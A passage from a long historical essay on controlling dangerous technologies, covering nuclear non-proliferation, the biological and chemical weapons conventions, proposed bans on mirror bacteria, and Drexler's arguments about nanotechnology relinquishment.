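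The order of events mattered more. The consultants had assumed that the United States would hand over its facilities in stages and had left most of the timetable to negotiation. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. An early step would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little in the first stages and could walk away after learning a good deal about its rival.

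They suggest that Baruch may have made the changes to limit the damage to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, to protect private companies (his plan gave them more of the mining and refining), or to avoid looking like a messenger for somebody else's ideas.

### Gromyko's reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with a ban. States would sign a convention promising never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all existing stocks within three months. Within six months each state would pass laws to punish violators. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto.

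| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority, with more left to private firms | National governments |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes a violator | Other states, acting on a clear warning | The treaty powers, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with the veto |

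Gromyko had a reasonable case for banning the weapons first. He told the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that a full system of control would take a long time to design even if the talks went well, and that governments could meanwhile outlaw a weapon used mainly to kill people in cities. They had already outlawed poison gas. When critics objected that a state might break the ban, he answered in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that a state might break any treaty.

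The comparison with gas is weaker than it sounds. The agreement Gromyko had in mind banned the use of gas in war, and many signatories kept stocks for retaliation. A state that broke the agreement would not have gained a decisive advantage, but one that secretly kept a few atomic bombs after everyone else had destroyed theirs might have. After more than three years of debate, a speaker in the UN General Assembly was still objecting that the Soviet plan banned the weapons without any effective means of enforcing the ban.

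Gromyko doubted that such means existed. In July 1946, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace. The American consultants held a similar view of inspecting national plants, but they concluded that states should not have such plants, whereas Gromyko concluded that states would have to trust one another.

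### Why neither side would go first

Each side's fears make the most sense if one imagines the deal collapsing halfway through. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would by then have revealed its uranium deposits and perhaps admitted foreign staff, while the United States would still have had its bombs, factories and experienced engineers. Gromyko called the plan an international trust under American control, in which American companies would give the orders. This was propaganda, but the plan would have left the American monopoly in place for years, and the consultants had told their own government that this was an advantage.

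Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed all its bombs within three months, and nobody would have inspected Soviet laboratories. The Soviet Union could have signed the convention and continued its own bomb project, which had sped up after Hiroshima.

A compromise was conceivable. In December 1945 the State Department had presented the Soviets with an earlier plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one had finished, so that concessions on both sides could overlap. The United States could also have been more generous than it was, since Acheson's committee estimated that the secrets needed for the opening discussions might save a capable country at most one year of a five-year effort. But overlapping stages would not have removed the difficulty that the United States was giving up weapons while the Soviet Union was giving up secrecy. If the deal failed,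 the United States could have rebuilt its bombs, because its engineers would still have known how, but the Soviet Union could not have made the location of a mine secret again.

Ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American approach at the end of December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because the plan was pointless without the Soviet Union, the state most likely to build the next bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. By then the United States had more than 100 bombs, up from fewer than 20 in 1947, and ten years later the world's total was above 10,000.

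Some of Baruch's changes clearly made agreement harder, but Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the talks fail. American-Soviet relations were deteriorating over many issues, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating mainly for show. The Soviets were too, though they also wanted to learn about the American programme. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable.

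Nobody tried international ownership in 1946, so we can learn little from that year about whether it could work. We can learn more about how such an idea becomes policy. Zaidi and Dafoe infer that radical schemes can win official support when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics has recently failed. But that support can be shallow, because people join for different reasons. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and came round to international control after finding that it did not. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that a single case, in which one shock could have changed the outcome, proves little by itself. People have still proposed AI projects modelled on the Baruch Plan.

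### The compromise of 1968

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, was the main diplomatic answer to the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join and keep their weapons. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. A member may withdraw on three months' notice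 if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Gromyko had wanted nuclear weapons destroyed at once, while Baruch had wanted working controls in place first. The NPT settled the dispute by having most of the world give up the option of nuclear weapons first. Its controls have more or less worked for over fifty years, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

It also left reactors and enrichment plants in national hands, with inspectors to check what states do with them, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had called hopeless. The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body in Vienna. Their system, called safeguards, is basically bookkeeping. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it, and monitor it between visits with seals and cameras. They aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity",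 roughly what a first bomb would take, allowing for waste. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material a state could put into a bomb quickly, the inspectors try to detect a loss within about a month.

Bookkeeping works best when the quantities are small. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors must rely on cameras and seals to show that nobody has removed any. These safeguards also don't cover plants that the state has not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT in apparently good standing, had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a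 stricter but voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice.

Still, the consultants were too pessimistic. No state is yet known to have built a bomb with material it secretly removed from a plant under full safeguards. The states that wanted a bomb stayed outside the treaty, left it, or built undeclared plants.

### Nine states, and one that stopped

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Besides the five, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, and North Korea, which left it. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has any. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them to Russia within about five years, though it is doubtful that any of them could have fired the missiles independently.

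South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It made six in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was isolated because of white-minority rule and its army was fighting Soviet- and Cuban-backed forces in Angola. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. IAEA inspectors then checked the production records to see whether all the enriched uranium was accounted for.

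The treaty probably did not cause this decision. The Cuban troops were leaving, the Soviet threat was fading, and de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Critics have also suspected that his government did not want to leave the bombs to a black-majority successor. But the treaty did give South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had destroyed its bombs, which it needed because a government that disarms in secret gets little credit unless someone independent can confirm it.

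### Enforcing the treaty by force

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The accounting system had worked, but enforcement failed. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. It negotiated a freeze instead, which broke down in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and had tested five more by the end of 2017.

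Iran took the ambiguous route that the consultants had worried about. In 2002 an opposition group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. Iran said the plant would make fuel for power stations, which the NPT allows. The same machines can produce fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run, so the dispute was about Iran's intentions. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only a small stockpile in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. Weapons designers usually want about 90%, but most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 60%.

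On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft attacked three of them, including the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The bombing damaged the plants, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors. They could no longer say where the uranium was, and the outside world lost much of its knowledge of the programme.

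Earlier attacks had mixed results too. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more people and money into the secret uranium enrichment effort that inspectors uncovered ten years later. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria does not appear to have tried again. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that turned out to no longer exist.

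The UN Security Council authorised none of these attacks. The attackers were nuclear-armed states acting on their own judgement, and one of them, Israel, has never joined the treaty. This is a milder version of the problem with any ban that needs a strong enforcer. The states attacked also could not yet retaliate with a nuclear weapon, while North Korea, which completed its weapon, has not been attacked. A government watching could reasonably conclude that the danger is greatest just before the first test.

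### What limited the spread?

The gap between Kennedy's 25 nuclear-armed states and today's nine, which supporters of the NPT cite, is weak evidence for the treaty because Kennedy was describing a possibility. The number of members also proves little, since a state that did not want a bomb loses nothing by signing. States that had a programme and ended it are more useful to examine. Maas's count of 31 to 38 programmes considered or begun suggests that more than twenty stopped short of a weapon.

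American pressure on allies explains several of the most important cases of restraint. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea backed down and ratified the NPT in 1975. Taiwan gave up its work under similar pressure more than once, the last time in 1988. West Germany and Japan, which both had the industry to build a bomb, relied on American protection instead. But alliance with the United States did not stop Britain and France, which were in NATO when they built their weapons. France did so partly because it doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

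The cost of nuclear weapons is enough to put off an undecided government, but not one that believes its survival depends on having them. Cost probably helped persuade Sweden, a neutral country capable of building a bomb, to drop its plans in the 1960s in favour of conventional forces. It did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, though both were poor.

Argentina and Brazil fit neither explanation well. They were rivals with no credible American nuclear guarantee, both had enrichment plants outside safeguards, and both had refused to join the NPT. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers in the 1980s, the two countries opened their plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other country. Each wanted to know what the other was doing, and the inspections let it find out. They joined the NPT only later in the decade.

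So the treaty does not seem to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons by itself. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa built their bombs outside it, and North Korea withdrew. The treaty made it easier for other countries to keep going without the bomb. A Swedish or South Korean government could see that its neighbours were under inspection too, and an American president who wanted to press an ally to forgo nuclear weapons had a standard document for it to sign. Those benefits are considerable, but they depend on governments having some other reason not to build a bomb.

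### The bargain under strain

Most other members are not satisfied that the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,200 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia and the United States held about 87% of the 2025 total. China had around 600 warheads and was adding about 100 a year.

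New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections under it stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022, and scheduled the next conference for April 2026. Even a successful conference cannot set a binding timetable for disarmament without the nuclear powers' consent.

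Many of the frustrated states have gone back to something like Gromyko's idea. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright and leaves many details of verification until a nuclear power decides to join. No nuclear power has joined, and neither have America's NATO allies.

If alliances did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, the greater danger to the NPT comes from allies that stop trusting American protection. South Korea has the reactors, the engineers and a nuclear-armed neighbour, and in several recent polls about 70% of respondents said they wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons.

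## Biology: a weapons ban without inspectors, and mirror life

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons for all its members, including the great powers, but it has no inspectors. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, let five states keep their bombs and sent inspectors to check on everyone else.

The United States gave up its own germ weapons before there was a treaty. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and by 1972 the army had destroyed its stocks. The official reason was that the weapons had little military use. Germs take days to make a soldier ill, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale. It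 argues that planners more plausibly feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which a hostile poor country could use to offset America's nuclear arsenal. On that reading, Nixon gave up weapons of little value to the United States in the hope of keeping them from countries that would gain much more from them.

Britain had proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Until then, arms-control talks had always dealt with germ and chemical weapons together. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft banned research as well as weapons and included on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

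*Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the treaty's main terms. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to pass them on. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

Members may still keep any germ or toxin for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on whether its owner means to make a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty has no inspectors, and if it did, they would have to work out the owner's intent. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused country may hold a veto there.

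### The Soviet programme

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Convention. Leitenberg describes four main parts, under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites, plus an island in the Aral Sea for open-air tests. At least seven factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of germs within a year of receiving the order. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, puts the programme's staff at 65,000.

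Managers hid the purpose of the work from most of the people doing it. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2019) describe a system of cover stories, which the Soviets called legends. People living near a Biopreparat institute heard that it did civilian work, and about 15% of its work was civilian, to make the story believable. Another cover story, the closed legend, was that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of 4,200 staff had the clearance to know that the programme was offensive. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist, later scoffed at the idea that his colleagues could not guess this.

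Soviet motives are harder to establish because the government's records are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if he offered it weapons. The KGB also told the programme's scientists in briefings that the Americans were secretly continuing their own weapons programme. A Soviet delegation led by the health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and the minister complained that the tour was superficial.

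The United States had made this suspicion worse. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to report that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg calls this incomprehensibly foolish, but after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists he concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans really had stopped. If so, inspections in the United States would have removed an excuse that supporters of the Soviet programme used on their colleagues, but might not have ended the programme.

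The outside world had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The leak killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The United States protested repeatedly but had no right to inspect the plant.

The proof came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he revealed a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or diplomats pressed the Soviet government to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev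 knew about the programme and denied that it existed. When Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the foreign ministry a draft reply to the accusations, the deputy foreign minister said he knew that nothing in the draft was true.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the same officials in charge. Russia agreed that year to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories. It then demanded matching access to American sites and long negotiations over definitions, and the arrangement had collapsed by 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, but Western aid had opened most of the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, which had moved to civilian work.

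### Why there is so little to count

Nuclear inspectors can do useful work by weighing material and checking it against records, partly because a missing kilogram of plutonium can't be regrown from what remains. But a single bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, weighing roughly 280 grams, if food and space lasted. A government could truthfully declare its entire stock of a germ in the morning and have far more by the following evening.

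Biological weapons also have no equivalent of the uranium mine, because most of the germs that armies have considered occur in nature, in soil or in sick animals, though smallpox no longer does. The steel tanks used to grow them are also used to make vaccines, antibiotics and yeast. A well-run plant could remove most of the evidence before inspectors could fly in.

Determined inspectors can still uncover a secret weapons program. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams in Iraq noticed that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made germ weapons, some of them at a factory it had presented as an animal feed plant. But this took four years, and the teams had powers that no government would accept unless it had just lost a war.

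Members of the Convention spent a decade looking for a milder system. Government experts studied possible verification methods from 1991 to 1994. Formal talks began in 1995 on a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a cheat and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. According to the Maryland slides, that decision destroyed any chance of verification, and a state had been able to cheat for 18 years without verification in place.

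Visits to declared sites would probably not have exposed a laboratory as well disguised as Vector, which could have shown its guests real vaccine research. But deceiving visiting biologists year after year would have been riskier for a state than only having to write letters. After rejecting the protocol, the United States had to rely on defectors and intelligence agencies, which had missed nine-tenths of the Soviet effort. The convention's members began discussing verification again in 2022.

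Defensive research also carries a risk. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A weapons ban does little to stop such a person, because his defensive research was legal.

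Still, the Convention achieved something. No government now claims a right to germ weapons, whereas several openly defend their nuclear ones. The ban also made cheating less useful. Zilinskas explains that the Soviet programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one because it was illegal, so very few generals knew about it. An army can hardly plan and train for a weapon its planners don't know about. The slides describe a huge research and production effort with weak means of delivery, whose intended targets historians still cannot identify. Leitenberg found no delivery system that could reach any part of the United States beyond Alaska.

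It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to keeping the number of known programmes small. Some Soviet officers also thought biological weapons were ineffective and that a nuclear power did not need them. The ban may have lasted mostly because generals did not much want the weapons it prohibited.

### Chemical weapons: a treaty with inspectors

Governments did accept inspectors for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watched states destroy their stocks and regularly inspects ordinary chemical plants. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of gas, the gas does not multiply as germs do, and the treaty lists the chemicals used to make it, so the OPCW can compare what a factory buys with what it sells.

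Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had the largest stock and, according to the Maryland slides, had destroyed none of it by April 2001, but it finished in 2017. When the United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, no declared stocks remained anywhere. No treaty has achieved anything comparable for nuclear weapons.

The violations involve weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin again in 2017, killing more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then used its veto to end their mandate. Britain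 holds Russia responsible for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with a Soviet-designed nerve agent, which also killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Russia denies responsibility.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever done so, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. The inspectors dealt very well with the stocks that governments were willing to give up. They also established that Syria was lying, though they could not make it stop. Nobody could establish that the Soviet Union was lying about its germ weapons.

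### Aum Shinrikyo

A treaty between states constrains private groups only through national laws and police. The private group that has tried hardest to make biological weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming. It had thousands of followers, a lot of money and some science graduates, and Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious group.

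Aum tried biological weapons first. From 1990 its members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 they released anthrax from the roof of a building in the city, and neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists later tested a sample and found a strain used in animal vaccines, which is harmless to people.

Aum then turned to sarin, killing eight people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 its members released the gas on Tokyo underground trains during the morning rush hour, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The gas was impure and the method of release crude, because Asahara was rushing to disrupt an expected police raid. Aum had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as intended.

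Aum's biological weapons effort lacked a dangerous germ and a good way to spread it. Its members worked in secret, so they could not ask outside experts for help, and Asahara tended to promote the devoted over the competent. The Soviet Union had needed tens of thousands of people and decades of practice to solve similar problems. The need for such practical skill has limited the number of states and groups capable of making biological weapons, much as scarce uranium does for nuclear weapons. But inspectors cannot lock up skill, and better instruments and commercial laboratory services gradually reduce the need for it. Aum's failure in the early 1990s is therefore less reassuring about a later group with the same aims.

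### Mirror life

Biologists now have a chance to ban mirror organisms before anyone has made one. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property chemists call chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Its molecules would fit together as well as an ordinary cell's do, but they would fit badly with those of existing life.

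Immune defences depend heavily on molecules fitting together. Some immune cells have receptors shaped to bind molecules common in bacteria, and binding triggers a response. Other cells swallow the bacterium, cut its proteins into short pieces and display the pieces on their own surface, which helps the body start making antibodies. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) fear that mirror bacteria would weaken the response at each stage. They cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

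Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in might keep multiplying. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so they might infect people, livestock and crops. Outdoors, the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They would find less food, because many nutrients are also chiral. But some common nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these to sustain them.

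Thirty-eight authors published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. Some had hoped to create a mirror bacterium themselves, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. They estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments, but they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

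They did not think containment would be enough. Scientists could make the bacterium dependent on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, and anyone who had the bacterium could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could spread a remedy through every forest and ocean.

All this is inferred from the parts of a mirror bacterium, because no whole one exists. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. The immune system recognises intruders partly by sugar-based molecules called glycans, whose handedness varies between species. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from KZ24.news,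 British government science advisers noted that the mismatch in handedness might also make it harder for mirror bacteria to infect ordinary cells. That would matter less if, as Adamala and colleagues suspect, the bacteria could grow in the body's fluids and tissues without infecting cells. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, wants laboratories to test whether immune defences detect mirror molecules, which they can do without making anything alive.

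### Why this ban should be easier

A mirror bacterium would make a poor weapon for a state, since its own population would have no more protection than the enemy's. A ban would also do little harm to medicine. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a mirror organism. Few laboratories could attempt the whole project, and the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying. The incentives look much more like a stag hunt than a nuclear power's do, because a scientist who is sure that nobody else will build a mirror bacterium has little reason to build one.

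Anthrax grows in the wild, but for now chemists have to make the building blocks of a mirror cell, which creates a chokepoint. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of mirror nucleosides and of short strands of mirror DNA and RNA. This would work only until somebody created a living mirror cell, because it would make its own parts.

Acting early also matters because the risk grows with the number of laboratories able to build a mirror bacterium. If ten laboratories could build one and each had a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one would do it within thirty years would be 26%. With a hundred laboratories, it would be 95%. The person most likely to build one is probably a well-meaning researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated, another case of the unilateralist's curse. Keeping the last steps difficult therefore does more good than persuading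 most scientists, and Adamala and colleagues want several slow and expensive obstacles in the way of anyone who tries.

The agreements that governments and scientists have reached so far are mostly voluntary. The Sloan Foundation, an American charity that pays for research, has said it will not support the creation of mirror organisms, and other funders have followed. The US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million in 2019 towards designing and building mirror cells. A conference in 2025 produced a declaration that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. When Ireland wrote in February 2026, there was still no sign of a moratorium. Fady found this disappointing because he saw no good objection to a rule against research aimed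 directly at creating mirror life.

John Glass, who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome and co-wrote the warning, does not want to rely on promises. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* quotes his call to "pass laws to ensure nobody can" build mirror life. The research organisation RAND has considered a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly all states have joined. But whether the Convention prohibits a germ depends on its purpose, and someone who made a mirror bacterium out of curiosity or to produce medicines would have a peaceful one. A useful rule would have to forbid the organism itself, whatever its maker intended.

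The sharpest disagreement is over which steps toward a mirror organism to ban. Adamala and colleagues would forbid making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would put no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules or most research into synthetic cells. The mirror ribosome falls between these and is the hard case. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror version would bring mirror life closer. It would also make it much easier for companies to produce mirror drugs in a test tube, without a living cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Researchers in medicine and biotechnology worry that banning earlier steps would stop useful work. They are right that the harm to research grows quickly as a ban covers earlier steps, but a ban on the organism alone would let laboratories legally complete nearly all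 the difficult steps.

There may be less time than originally estimated. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports two advances that George Church, another co-author of the warning, considers significant. In July 2026 researchers announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell with normal chirality that could feed, grow and replicate. Church's laboratory has altered how ordinary cells assemble proteins so that they can use non-standard building blocks. Neither advance produced a mirror cell, but both came from work that the 2024 proposal would mostly have left unrestricted. Scientists met in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss the danger again.

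### Asilomar and the edited babies

Biologists have paused their own work before. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, in case they produced a dangerous microbe. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk, while still deferring the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines based on this agreement the next year, and relaxed them later as the feared accidents did not happen.

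Asilomar, which is often held up as a model, mainly gave scientists a way to continue their research. They wanted the technique badly and had to wait only months. They also left weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and their government was by then starting to use the same methods in the programme Ovchinnikov had promoted.

The birth of gene-edited children in 2018 shows the danger of relying on scientific opinion alone. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had declared it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and there was broad public agreement. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, did it anyway, trying to make twin girls resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

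He Jiankui needed only a small team and a technique that thousands of laboratories already used. A mirror bacterium would take far more people, money and time, which would give colleagues and suppliers more chances to notice. Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans, and some advised him against them, but none raised the alarm publicly before the twins were born.

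## Nanotechnology: Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler worried about machines that could multiply like bacteria. He described assemblers, molecular-sized machines that would build things by moving molecules into place. With the right instructions, assemblers could make a rocket engine, a device for repairing cells, or more assemblers. The first one might take decades to develop, but a machine that copied itself every thousand seconds would have about 68 billion descendants after ten hours, as long as materials and energy lasted.

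Drexler called a machine that copies itself a replicator, and he feared that one designed to operate outdoors could ruin the planet. Joy quotes Drexler's warning that artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field nicknamed this outcome grey goo.

Drexler considered accidents fairly easy to prevent. Engineers could build in a counter that stopped a replicator after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. They could also design it so that a copying error would make it fail instead of evolve. These precautions would not stop a government or a criminal from deliberately building a dangerous replicator without them.

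### Why Drexler rejected a ban

Drexler considered the ways of stopping the research and rejected each one. Scientists who refused to take part would leave the work to others. A ban in one country or alliance could do even more harm. Protest movements win only where the public has power, so their greatest success would let a more repressive state take the lead. He saw a better case for unilateral nuclear disarmament, because a nuclear power can flatten a country without being able to govern it, which leaves an unarmed population with ways to resist. But he expected replicators and advanced AI to let an aggressor rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis".

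A worldwide treaty appealed to him more, but he saw no place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, whereas ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or commercial benefits. Inspectors would also be looking for microscopic machines, and to be sure of finding them, each side's experts would have to work constantly inside the other side's laboratories. Rivals who could accept that might as well do the research together.

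To suppress the research by force, one power would have to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, give up its own research with nobody to compel it, and watch the whole world forever. Drexler thought that only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop independent work indefinitely. He thought such policing, if done by anything like a modern government, would be about as dangerous as the technology itself.

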